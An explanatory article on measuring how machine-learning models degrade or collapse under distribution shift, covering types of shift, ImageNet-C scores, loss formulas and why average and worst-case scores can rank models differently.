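# Average and worst-case degradation scores: measuring whether trained models fail gradually or collapse under distribution shift

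## What it means for a model to degrade or collapse

Average and worst-case degradation scores summarise how much a machine-learning model's performance drops when the data differ from its training data. The average score is the mean drop over a set of test conditions, and the worst-case score is the largest drop. Both scores matter when deploying a model, because two models with equal results on ordinary test data can behave very differently under other conditions. One may lose a little performance in every unfamiliar condition, while the other performs well in most and fails almost completely in a few. Researchers tend to call a limited, gradual drop "graceful degradation" and near-total failure "collapse" or "catastrophic failure". These terms are imprecise unless the writer states what changed between training and testing, and how large or sudden a drop counts.

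### Distribution shift

A road-scene classifier is a program that receives a camera image and returns a label such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "stop sign". Its developers might collect many labelled photographs of German roads, taken by day in fair weather. They hold some back and train the program on the rest, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels are correct for most of those photographs. They then measure its accuracy on the photographs they held back. This accuracy is called the clean score, and it is the baseline for measuring later losses.

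The clean score predicts performance on the road only if the road looks like the held-back photographs. Here, a distribution describes how often each kind of image appears, and with which label. The training distribution is the source of the data the model learned from, and the test distribution is the source of the data on which it is later evaluated or used. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume the two are identical, which is called the "closed-world" assumption. For a vehicle on public roads, this assumption will eventually fail. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

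Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three types on that basis.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when images are darker and have less contrast but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. They list several causes of such shifts. The weather may be worse than the designers planned for, with more rain or fog. The vehicle may develop a fault, such as a blurred camera or a vibrating mounting. The training images may also have been a skewed sample, since some scenes are too dangerous or too expensive to photograph.

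Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, while the examples under each label look the same as before. If the classifier moves from motorways to a city centre, cyclists become far more frequent, but each one still looks like the cyclists in the training set. A model trained where cyclists were rare will tend to assign unclear shapes to a more common label. Label shift is hard to separate from covariate shift, because a change in the mix of labels usually changes the mix of images too.

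Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across regions of the United States. Road markings can also differ in meaning between countries. A yellow line along the road separates opposing traffic in the United States but marks a temporary layout around roadworks in Germany. The two images can be nearly identical and still need different labels, so improving a model's perception would not help.

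A real change of scene usually combines several types of shift. A new country, for example, brings unfamiliar sign designs, a different share of scooters and lorries, and some markings with a different meaning. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish failures by whether they fall inside the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the designers of an autonomous system undertake to show that it is safe. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, even if it appears in only a handful of training images. The model may also have failed to learn some signs that the training data do contain, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. All three failures produce the same wrong label in a test, but the designers never undertook to prevent the one involving the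 Chinese sign.

Measuring the effect of a shift requires a shifted setting, which is a test condition that differs from training in a stated way, such as fog at strength 3 on a five-step scale, photographs taken at night, or photographs from Japan. Fog has a natural order from weak to strong, which is called its severity. A list of countries has no such order, and this affects what "collapse" can mean.

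Evaluators choose which settings to test, and a comparison between models is fair only if they test every model on the same ones. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) gives a careful example from outside road scenes. Neural operators are networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations, such as those for fluid flow or option prices. The paper's tests move the parameters of an equation beyond the training range, introduce new kinds of boundary condition, change the resolution of the grid, run predictions further into the future than in training, and add small disturbances to the input. Some of these tests make no sense for some equations, but for each equation the list is fixed and the same for every architecture. No model gets extra training on the shifted data. This rule matters because once developers have trained a road classifier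 on foggy photographs, for example, fog of that kind is no longer a shift for it.

### From broken parts to unfamiliar data

The term "graceful degradation" came into machine learning from the engineering of reliable computer systems, where the disturbance was mostly a fault in the system rather than an unusual input. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) proposed a way to define the idea for programs. A program satisfies its preferred specification while conditions are good. If the environment deteriorates, it falls back on a weaker specification that permits some behaviour its designers would rather avoid but will tolerate. The disturbances they had in mind included crashed machines, broken network links, timing problems (such as reading a value too soon after another process wrote it), conflicts between processes, and security breaches.

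Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, treated a system as a set of components, each either working or failed, and asked how much utility the whole still provides. In this engineering sense, a system degrades gracefully if failures reduce its utility gradually. In their example, a lift's dispatcher normally tells the drive controller which floor to go to next. If the dispatcher fails, the drive controller stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets people where they are going. They called the opposite extreme a "brittle" system, in which the failure of any one component stops everything.

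The phrase "graceful degradation" is also used for artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. What a network has learned is spread over its weights rather than stored in any one place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, on the movement in cognitive science that explains the mind through such networks, lists graceful degradation among their attractions. When input is noisy or units are destroyed, the network's response becomes somewhat less accurate but remains appropriate, whereas noise and lost circuitry typically make a classical computer fail.

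That account covers both destroying units, which damages only the model, and adding noise to the input, which changes only the data and is therefore a small distribution shift. There is no obvious reason why a network that tolerates one should tolerate the other.

By the time of Dymond's *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021), a survey centred on computer vision, unfamiliar data had become the main concern. Dymond first gives the older meaning, resilience when parts of a system stop working, and cites Herlihy and Wing, whose own list of disturbances was wider. He then interprets the term for machine learning as keeping the drop in performance as small as possible as the data move further from the training distribution. The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* has a similar definition, under which a system gets only slowly or marginally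 worse when things go wrong. It uses an unexpected input as the example and gives brittleness as the opposite.

Distance from the training data thus replaced the number of broken parts. This change creates a problem that the definitions do not address. An engineer can list the components of a lift, which can fail in a very large but finite number of combinations, but nobody can list all the unfamiliar images a road classifier might receive. A claim that a model degrades gracefully therefore always refers to a chosen set of shifted settings, and the model could still collapse in a setting outside that set.

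Dymond's idea also covers more than lost accuracy. He worries most about how models fail, since they often give wrong answers on unfamiliar images with high confidence. He imagines a drone surveying a coast after a tsunami. It could degrade gracefully by warning its operator that a scene lies outside its training, or by reporting that an area is flooded without naming the type of land underneath. It could also request new labels and retrain. Under a score that counts only correct labels, a drone that warns its operator or asks for help does no better than one that is confidently wrong. Most degradation scores have this limitation because they measure only the size of the drop in accuracy, which is one part of Dymond's definition.

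The older, hardware sense of graceful degradation is still in use, so a search for the phrase will return papers on both hardware faults and distribution shift. In *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, Senysh and Bychkov (2025) design a network in which each neuron runs on its own cheap microcontroller, and by graceful degradation they mean that predictions get only slightly worse when several controllers fail. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) defines a completely fault-tolerant network as one with an allowed error of zero, and a gracefully degrading network as one with an allowed error above zero. Someone has to choose how much error to allow, whether the network is facing hardware faults or unfamiliar data.

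### Two readings of "catastrophic"

Writers use "catastrophic" to describe either the shape of a decline in performance or its depth. In the first sense, performance holds steady as severity grows and then drops steeply. In the second, performance in some setting is very low, however it got there. Invented accuracies for four road classifiers in increasingly thick fog show that a model can have either property without the other.

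| Classifier | No fog | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 91% | 89% | 88% | 63% | 61% |
| B | 92% | 76% | 60% | 44% | 28% | 12% |
| C | 92% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 14% | 11% |
| D | 92% | 90% | 87% | 83% | 79% | 74% |

Classifier D degrades gracefully and classifier C collapses, on any reasonable definition. The other two are harder to place. A drops abruptly, losing 25 points between strengths 3 and 4, but it still labels most images correctly in the thickest fog. B loses 16 points at every step and ends up nearly useless. A therefore looks worse if we judge by how abruptly accuracy falls, and B looks worse if we judge by how far it falls. Graceful degradation in the full sense requires a decline that is both gradual and limited.

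The shape reading needs an ordered scale, so it suits experiments that raise severity step by step but not a list of countries or hospitals. It also depends on the spacing of the steps. If the tests on B had covered only strengths 1 and 5, its steady slope would look like a sudden fall from 76% to 12%. The depth reading works in any setting, ordered or not, which is probably why it is more common. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) follows it in using the phrase "fail catastrophically", which does not specify how quickly the failure arrives. The paper warns that a neural operator may fail this way on inputs dominated by frequencies that its training did not cover well, even when its scores on familiar data look excellent.

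Shelton and Koopman defined graceful degradation as a gradual loss of utility. But their first measure recorded only whether utility had reached zero, because they found it hard to determine how much each working component contributes to utility above that point.

No agreed threshold separates degradation from collapse on either reading. A threshold for shape would have to specify how many points a model must lose, and over how large a step, to count as a cliff. A threshold for depth would be the accuracy below which a model counts as collapsed, and that depends on the task. With ten equally common labels, random guessing gets 10% right, so B at its worst is barely better than guessing. With two, guessing gets 50%, and A's 61% would look almost as bad. The threshold also depends on how the model is used. Shelton and Koopman point out that one must first decide what "working" means for the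 whole system, since a car still works without a radio but not without brakes. A claim that one model collapses and another does not is hard to interpret without a stated threshold.

Research in a neighbouring field shows how conclusions can depend on the definition of collapse. "Model collapse" is the decline of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of it in the literature. One requires a "catastrophic" rise in error, and they note that "catastrophic" is often left undefined. They also describe two research groups that reached opposite conclusions about the same curve, in which error rose and then levelled off, because one group counted any rise as collapse and the other counted only a rise without limit.

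Two other uses of "collapse" have little to do with distribution shift. Mode collapse occurs when a generative model stops producing some of the kinds of output in its training data or blurs them together. Neural collapse is a harmless pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers, when the internal representations of all examples with the same label converge towards a single point.

### Capacity, architecture and seed

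Studies of degradation usually try to explain why one model loses more performance than another, and the most common explanations are model size and design.

Capacity is how complex a function a model can represent. Researchers do not measure it directly for large networks, so they use the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, as a rough guide. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) does this for its higher-capacity networks, giving about 5.3 million parameters for EfficientNet-b0 and about 25 million for ResNet-50, both image classifiers. These two networks also differ in structure, so a difference in their performance on foggy images would not by itself show that size was the cause.

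A network's architecture is the set of units it has and how they connect. In the simplest case, signals run from input units through one or more layers of hidden units to output units. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into pieces and computes each piece's representation using information from the others. A convolutional network and a transformer can have the same number of parameters.

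Chance also affects how a model performs. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a computer generates both from a single number, the seed. Training the same architecture on the same photographs with a different seed produces a slightly different model with slightly different errors. If one architecture beats another by three points in thick fog after one training run each, the gap might reflect the designs, or it might be no larger than the gap between two runs of the same design. Researchers ordinarily check by training each design several times with different seeds.

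## How the scores are calculated

Testing several models, each trained with several seeds, in many shifted settings produces a large table of results. Average and worst-case degradation scores reduce that table to two numbers per model. To calculate them, an evaluator has to choose the settings and a reference to measure losses against, express each result as a loss, and combine the losses. Any of these choices can change which model scores best.

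### Settings and reference

Both scores depend on which settings are tested. Adding easy settings lowers the average loss but leaves the maximum unchanged. Suppose a model loses 2, 2, 3, 4 and 44 points in five settings, which gives a mean loss of 11 and a maximum of 44. If the evaluator adds five mild settings in which the model loses 2 points each, the mean falls to 6.5 and the maximum stays at 44. The maximum can only rise or stay the same as settings are added, so a worst-case score over fifty settings is not comparable with one over five.

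A plain average also treats every setting as equally common. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions such as blur or snow, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Those frequencies are rarely known. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the maximum, which needs no weights. The paper tests forecasting models on data from faulty sensors and has no estimate of how common each fault is. With the maximum, however, a fault that almost never happens can decide a model's score.

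The most direct comparison is with the same trained model's score on clean versions of the same test examples. Windmann and colleagues run each model on a sample of intact sensor readings, then inject a fault into those readings and run the model again. The values to be forecast stay the same, so any change in error comes from the fault.

Some studies compare a model with other models instead, so the result depends on which ones they choose. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares classifiers hardened against adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to fool a model) with ordinary classifiers by their accuracy on unaltered inputs. In one track, the hardened classifiers are on average 7.71 points less accurate than the best ordinary model but only 3.50 points less accurate than the median one.

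### Expressing the loss in one setting

Let $s_0$ be a model's clean score and $s_i$ its score in shifted setting $i$, both in per cent. The simplest loss is the difference in points:

$$d_i = s_0 - s_i$$

A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both losses of 10 points, even though the second model has lost half of its correct answers. Dividing by the clean score separates the two cases:

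$$p_i = 100 \times \frac{s_0 - s_i}{s_0}$$

The losses are now 11.1% and 50%. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about scientific images and text, uses this formula, written as one minus the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy.

The percentage still gives a model credit for answers it could get by guessing. In a task with two equally common labels, a classifier that falls from 90% to 50% has lost everything it learned, but only 44% of its clean score. The remedy is to subtract the accuracy of random guessing, $c$, from the clean score in the denominator:

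$$q_i = 100 \times \frac{s_0 - s_i}{s_0 - c}$$

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of how corrupted text affects language models, reports the percentage of above-chance performance that a model retains. This percentage is 100 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it drops to chance, so the loss is 100 minus the percentage retained. Chance is $1/k$ for a task with $k$ labels. The percentage becomes unstable when a model's clean score is close to chance, because the formula divides by the difference between the two.

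Forecasting models have no accuracy, only an error $e$ that grows as the forecast gets worse. The usual loss for them is a ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{e_i}{e_0}$$

A ratio of 1 means the error did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. Windmann and colleagues use this ratio with the mean squared error, and the neural-operator tests described earlier use a similar one called a degradation factor. The ratio suits classifiers less well because it penalizes accurate ones heavily for small increases in error. A rise in error from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 30% to 60%.

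Writing $L_i$ for whichever loss the evaluator has chosen, and $n$ for the number of settings, the two scores are:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{i} L_i$$

A tail mean, which averages only the worst stated fraction of the losses, falls between them.

No published study appears to call these measures "average collapse" and "worst-case collapse". The closest term is the "collapse ratio" in *Data Curation Matters* (2025). It is the fraction of hyper-parameter combinations (choices made before training, such as the learning rate) whose models collapse on both of two test sets. It therefore measures how often training produces a model that collapses, rather than how much performance a given model loses under shift.

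### Three models in five settings

An invented example shows how the formulas behave. Models A and B both have a clean accuracy of 90%, and model C has 60%.

| Model | Clean | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| B | 90% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 46% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The next table gives the average loss and then the worst-case loss under each formula. Lower is better.

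| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 12 / 14 | 11 / 44 | 5 / 5 |
| Percentage of clean score | 13.3 / 15.6 | 12.2 / 48.9 | 8.3 / 8.3 |
| Ratio of errors | 2.20 / 2.40 | 2.10 / 5.40 | 1.13 / 1.13 |
| Chance-corrected, ten labels | 15.0 / 17.5 | 13.8 / 55.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Chance-corrected, two labels | 30.0 / 35.0 | 27.5 / 110.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |

B does better than A on average and worse in the worst case under all four formulas. The formulas can rank two models differently only if the models' clean scores differ. When the clean scores are equal, as they are here, each formula scales or shifts both models' point losses by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

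Model C has a different clean score, and it has the best average and worst-case scores in the first four rows, even though A is at least 21 points more accurate in every setting. C loses little accuracy because its clean accuracy is already low. Only the last row, which corrects for chance, reverses the result. With two labels, C's clean accuracy is just 10 points above guessing, and the shift removes half of that margin. (B's worst-case loss exceeds 100% because its accuracy of 46% is below guessing.) With three or more equally common labels, C is again best on both scores, so correcting for chance identifies a weak model only if its clean accuracy was close to guessing.

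Real models can look like C. Windmann and colleagues' benchmark includes a dataset of measurements from an electricity transformer. On this dataset, a recurrent network called GRU has the smallest mean and maximum degradation, and its error rises by only 6.4% in its worst fault scenario. But its error on clean data is 0.664, which is worse than the 0.634 obtained by repeating the previous day's values. A linear model called DLinear has an error of 0.548 in its own worst fault scenario, which is still lower than GRU's error on clean data.

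On data from motorway traffic sensors, a transformer called PatchTST has the largest mean degradation of the seven models tested, with its error rising by about 30% on average. It still has the lowest average error under faults because its error on clean data is so much lower than the other models'.

Whether C's first-place ranking is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that a robustness measure should separate models only by their response to the shift, not by their ordinary task performance. They accept that, by this definition, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, since no change to the image can change its output. The definition is coherent, but it is not enough on its own for choosing a road classifier.

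*ControlledShifts* (2026) warns that relative degradation alone can mislead, and it scores the quality and the stability of its models separately. Windmann and colleagues also keep their figures separate, publishing the clean error, the worst-case ratio and the worst-case error. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, instead combines the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy with the shifted accuracy itself, so that for the same drop in points, a model with a lower clean accuracy gets a lower score. Separate figures seem better, because a reader of a combined score cannot tell whether a model did badly because it lost accuracy under the shift or because its accuracy was already low on clean data.

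### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Much of the current practice goes back to ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich altered its validation images by computer in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 shifted settings. Networks under test should not train on the corrupted images.

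Some corruptions are much harder than others. The authors used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, as a yardstick. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, which resembles scattered coloured specks. To put the corruptions on a common scale, they divide each network's error by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, its corruption error is:

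$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

The mCE measures how many mistakes a network makes on corrupted images, so a network can improve it just by being more accurate everywhere. Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed out that a network with a higher mCE may nevertheless be the one that degrades more gracefully. They therefore added a second score, which subtracts each network's clean error first:

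$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of these 15 values, each of which is a network's loss in points divided by AlexNet's. The two scores led to quite different conclusions about the networks that followed AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
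|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

Every later network in the table has a better mCE than AlexNet, but only DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 also have a better relative mCE. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 have a worse one. For example, ResNet-50 mislabels about 47% of JPEG-compressed images and AlexNet 61%, so ResNet-50 has the better corruption error, 77. But ResNet-50's error rose about 23 points from a clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet's rose 17 points from 43.5%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 132, which is worse than AlexNet's.

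Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points. Multiplying their published ratios by AlexNet's errors gives the approximate underlying accuracies. ResNet-50 falls from 76% on clean images to about 39% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet falls from 56.5% to about 21%. These losses are nearly equal in points, at 37 and 35, but ResNet-50 loses about 49% of its clean score while AlexNet loses about 63%, so ResNet-50 is considerably more robust by the relative measure.

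Both ImageNet-C scores are averages. Taking the maximum of the normalised values instead would not give a worst case in the usual sense, because those values are relative to AlexNet's. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is highest, at 146, for elastic transformation, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image and raises the model's error by about 31 points. Impulse noise raises its error by about 53 points, but the relative value is only 107 because AlexNet also does very badly on noise. Windmann and colleagues found the same problem when they applied these scores to forecasting models, using a naive forecast as the baseline instead of AlexNet. The normalised scores and their own error ratio picked the same worst scenario in only a minority of cases.

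ImageNet-C and its scores are still in use. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, such as a photograph turning into a painting, summarizes its results with the average relative corruption error. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) includes results on CIFAR-10-C, a version with smaller images and ten categories. Comparing mCE across papers requires care. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that studies have prepared the images in slightly different ways, and names the source of the AlexNet figures it divides by. It also reports the plain average error, which is calculated without them.

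### The order of aggregation

An evaluator who divides a model's losses by a reference model's can divide in each setting and then average the ratios, or average each model's losses first and then divide. Suppose the reference model loses 1 point in light rain and 20 in fog, and a new model loses 3 and 20. Dividing first gives ratios of 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so the new model seems twice as fragile. Averaging first gives 11.5 for the new model and 10.5 for the reference, a ratio of 1.10. The results differ because the mean of ratios gives great weight to settings where the reference loses very little.

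The relative mCE is a mean of ratios across corruptions, so a corruption that causes AlexNet only a small loss can raise it disproportionately. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has a relative mCE of 117.9, but dividing its average loss over all corruptions by AlexNet's would give about 114. Most of the gap comes from JPEG compression, where AlexNet's loss is small and SqueezeNet's relative error is 229. Within each corruption, ImageNet-C adds up the five severities before dividing, which prevents small losses at the mildest severities from having the same effect. If the denominator is a model's own clean score, it is the same in every setting, so averaging before or after dividing gives the same result.

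When a score uses the maximum, the result depends on whether losses are averaged before or after the maximum is taken, even without any division. Windmann and colleagues first average each of their eight fault types over all severities and then take the largest of the eight averages. They average over severities because two models that end up equally bad at the highest severity may have started to deteriorate at different points, which a test at the highest severity alone would miss. However, averaging also makes a sudden collapse at high severity count for less. Among the invented fog classifiers in the previous section, B lost 16 points at every step and C collapsed between strengths 3 and 4. B is worse on the average loss over the five strengths (48 points against 33), but C is worse on the largest loss at any single strength (81 points against 80). *CNS-Bench* reports real cases in which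 the average drop and the drop at a particular strength indicate different behaviour.

The order of calculation also matters when combining results across seeds. Suppose one design, trained twice, gives a model that loses 40 points in fog and 4 in snow, and another that loses 4 in fog and 40 in snow. Taking the worst case within each seed and then averaging gives 40. Averaging over seeds first gives 22 points in both settings, so the worst case is 22. Averaging over seeds first can never give the higher figure. Because people deploy a single trained model, the worst case within each seed is usually more relevant, and its spread across seeds is worth reporting too.

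The spread between seeds can be large. On air-quality data from Beijing, Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST with three seeds and obtained worst-case ratios of 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347, although the clean error only ranged from 0.330 to 0.338. The mean ratio, 2.06, is far from all three. The worst fault was a spike in the readings for the run with the highest ratio, and noise for the other two. The seed controlled both the training and the random search for training settings, and the run with the highest ratio had a wider network and a higher learning rate. For most other combinations of model and dataset, the three seeds gave nearly the same result.

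A column headed "worst" may also report a score on unshifted data. In *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026), it is the lowest score of any seed, and the paper states that it does not measure robustness to shift.

### Gains under shift and mismatched references

A model sometimes does better in a shifted setting than on clean data, which makes its loss negative. If it loses 20 points in one setting and gains 20 in another, its average loss is zero despite the substantial failure in the first. An evaluator can keep gains from offsetting losses by clipping, which means counting every gain as a loss of zero. This raises the average in the example to 10. The unclipped average is still useful as a measure of the overall change in performance, and either is defensible if the evaluator states which one is reported. Clipping changes the worst-case score only if the model improves in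 every setting.

A gain can also be a sign that the reference score is wrong. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated percentage losses from the results of earlier benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and its score is the total reward, called the return. One benchmark, RL-ViGen, had published returns for visually altered environments. For the unaltered environment, Wibowo and colleagues had to read values off the published learning curves with a digitising tool and average the last 10% of training. They call the resulting percentages approximate because the two sets of scores do not come from matched evaluations.

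The table gives returns for three of the seven learning methods in CARLA, a driving simulator. The last column shows the average and worst-case loss, calculated from the four percentages that Wibowo and colleagues report for each method.

| Method | Training reference | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New road layouts | Average / worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 90.42 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 | 47.9% / 96.4% |
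| SRM | 92.43 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 42.9% / 85.9% |
| DrQ | 38.37 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 39.4% / 58.3% |

SVEA's return appears to be 8.4% higher in easy weather than in clean conditions. It may have driven better in easy weather, but if its true clean return were 100 instead of 90.42, the same easy-weather return would be a 2% loss.

DrQ has the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-case loss of all seven methods. But it resembles model C, since its reference is less than half of SRM's. SRM collects far more reward in all three kinds of weather, and DrQ is ahead only on the new road layouts, by 16 to 13. Wibowo and colleagues print the raw returns beside the percentages because a smaller relative loss does not necessarily mean better performance. A small error in reading the curve could also erase DrQ's lead on the average, though its worst-case lead is much safer. If DrQ's reference were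 about 41 instead of 38.37, a difference of about 6%, SRM would have the lower average loss.

Two other methods have losses above 100% on the new road layouts because their returns there are below zero. A percentage is hard to interpret on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. If the clean return is negative, a deterioration can appear as a gain. For example, a fall from −100 to −200 gives a loss of −100%. Wibowo and colleagues propose a general evaluation framework that avoids this problem by rescaling every score between a fixed lowest and highest value for the task. With limits of −1,000 and 0, returns of −100 and −200 become 0.90 and 0.80, so the loss is 0.10.

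A second benchmark in the same paper, Robust Gymnasium, did include clean evaluations. An agent trained with the algorithm PPO to make a simulated two-legged figure run had a return of 5,751 without noise and 901 with noise added to its observations, a loss of 84%. Agents trained with noisy rewards did 10% to 18% better than this baseline in an environment without noise. Degradation is measured by testing the same trained agent with and without the shift, so these gains between separately trained agents do not count as negative degradation.

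## Why the average and the worst case can disagree

In the five-setting example above, model B lost slightly less than model A on average (11 points against 12) but much more in the worst case (44 against 14). The scores disagree because most of B's loss falls in one setting, while A's is spread over all five.

### The gap between mean and maximum

Let $L_1, \dots, L_K$ be a model's losses in $K$ settings, none of them negative, with mean $\bar L$ and maximum $M$. Then:

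$$\bar L \;\le\; M \;\le\; K\bar L$$

The first inequality holds because a mean cannot exceed the largest value in it. The second holds because $M$ is one term of the sum of all the losses, $K\bar L$. The mean equals the maximum when the model loses the same amount of performance in every setting. The maximum is $K$ times the mean when the model loses performance in only one setting.

The ratio $M/\bar L$ therefore runs from 1 to $K$ and measures how concentrated the failure is. Dividing it by $K$ gives the worst setting's share of the total loss. For A the ratio is 1.17 and the share is 23%, close to the 20% that an even spread over five settings would give. For B the ratio is 4 and the share is 80%.

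The inequalities also limit when the two scores can rank a pair of models differently. Suppose X's average loss is less than $1/K$ of Y's. X's maximum loss is at most $K$ times its average, so it is below Y's average and therefore below Y's maximum. X is then better on both scores. With five settings, the scores can disagree only if the two averages are within a factor of five. With the 75 settings of ImageNet-C, the factor is 75, so the limit excludes almost no pairs of models. For example, a model that loses one point on average over 75 settings could lose 75 points in one of them and none in the others.

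All this requires non-negative losses. If a model's performance improves in some settings, the second inequality can fail. Counting those improvements as zero loss restores it.

### The choice of settings

If an evaluator adds a setting in which the model loses $x$ points, the new mean is:

$$\bar L + \frac{x - \bar L}{K+1}$$

The mean therefore rises if $x$ is above the old mean and falls if $x$ is below it, but the maximum cannot fall.

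Adding a near-duplicate test can change which model has the better average while leaving the maxima the same. Suppose setting 5 is fog, and the evaluator adds a second fog test, made with different software, in which both models lose the same amount as in the first. B's average rises from 11 to 16.5 and A's from 12 to 12.3, so A now has the lower average as well. The maxima stay at 44 for B and 14 for A. The evaluator has learned almost nothing new, but fog now counts twice in the average. Real benchmarks also contain groups of similar tests. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur among its 15 corruptions, so noise and blur make up nearly half of its average.

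Removing a setting has the opposite effect. Without setting 5, B's largest loss is 4 points and A's is 13, and B is better on both scores. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) similarly notes that removing the worst test example would probably change a worst-case measure, and that a mean depends on how the examples were sampled. It adds that a difference between two classifiers is weak evidence that one is more robust if the test set happens to favour easy or hard examples.

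So a worst-case score is insensitive to repetition and very sensitive to omission. An average is moderately sensitive to both.

### Assumptions about deployment

If setting $i$ makes up a fraction $w_i$ of the model's actual use, the model's expected loss is $\sum_i w_i L_i$. The plain average sets every $w_i$ to $1/K$. The maximum is the largest value this sum can take under any choice of fractions, reached when all use falls in the worst setting, so we can compute it without knowing the fractions.

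In the example, a small change in the weights can reverse the average ranking. If setting 5 makes up a fraction $p$ of use and the other four settings share the rest equally, A's expected loss is $11.5(1-p) + 14p$ and B's is $2.75(1-p) + 44p$. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.226$, so B has the lower expected loss only when setting 5 makes up less than about 23% of use. Equal weighting sets $p$ to 0.2, just below that threshold. If setting 5 is fog on a road that has fog on 2% of days, B is clearly the better model by expected loss.

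Expected loss may still be the wrong criterion. It counts a loss of 40 points in one setting the same as a loss of 4 points in each of ten, but a road classifier that misses half the pedestrians in fog may be unacceptable however rare fog is. It also ignores who encounters which setting. The average describes every car if each one meets all five settings over a year, but if the settings are five countries and each car stays in one, it describes only the manufacturer's fleet, and drivers in the country where the classifier does worst never get the average performance.

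### Noise raises the maximum

An evaluator measures each loss on a finite number of test items, so each measurement includes some error. These errors partly cancel in the average, but the maximum is more likely to come from a setting whose loss was overestimated, so it tends to exceed the true worst-case loss.

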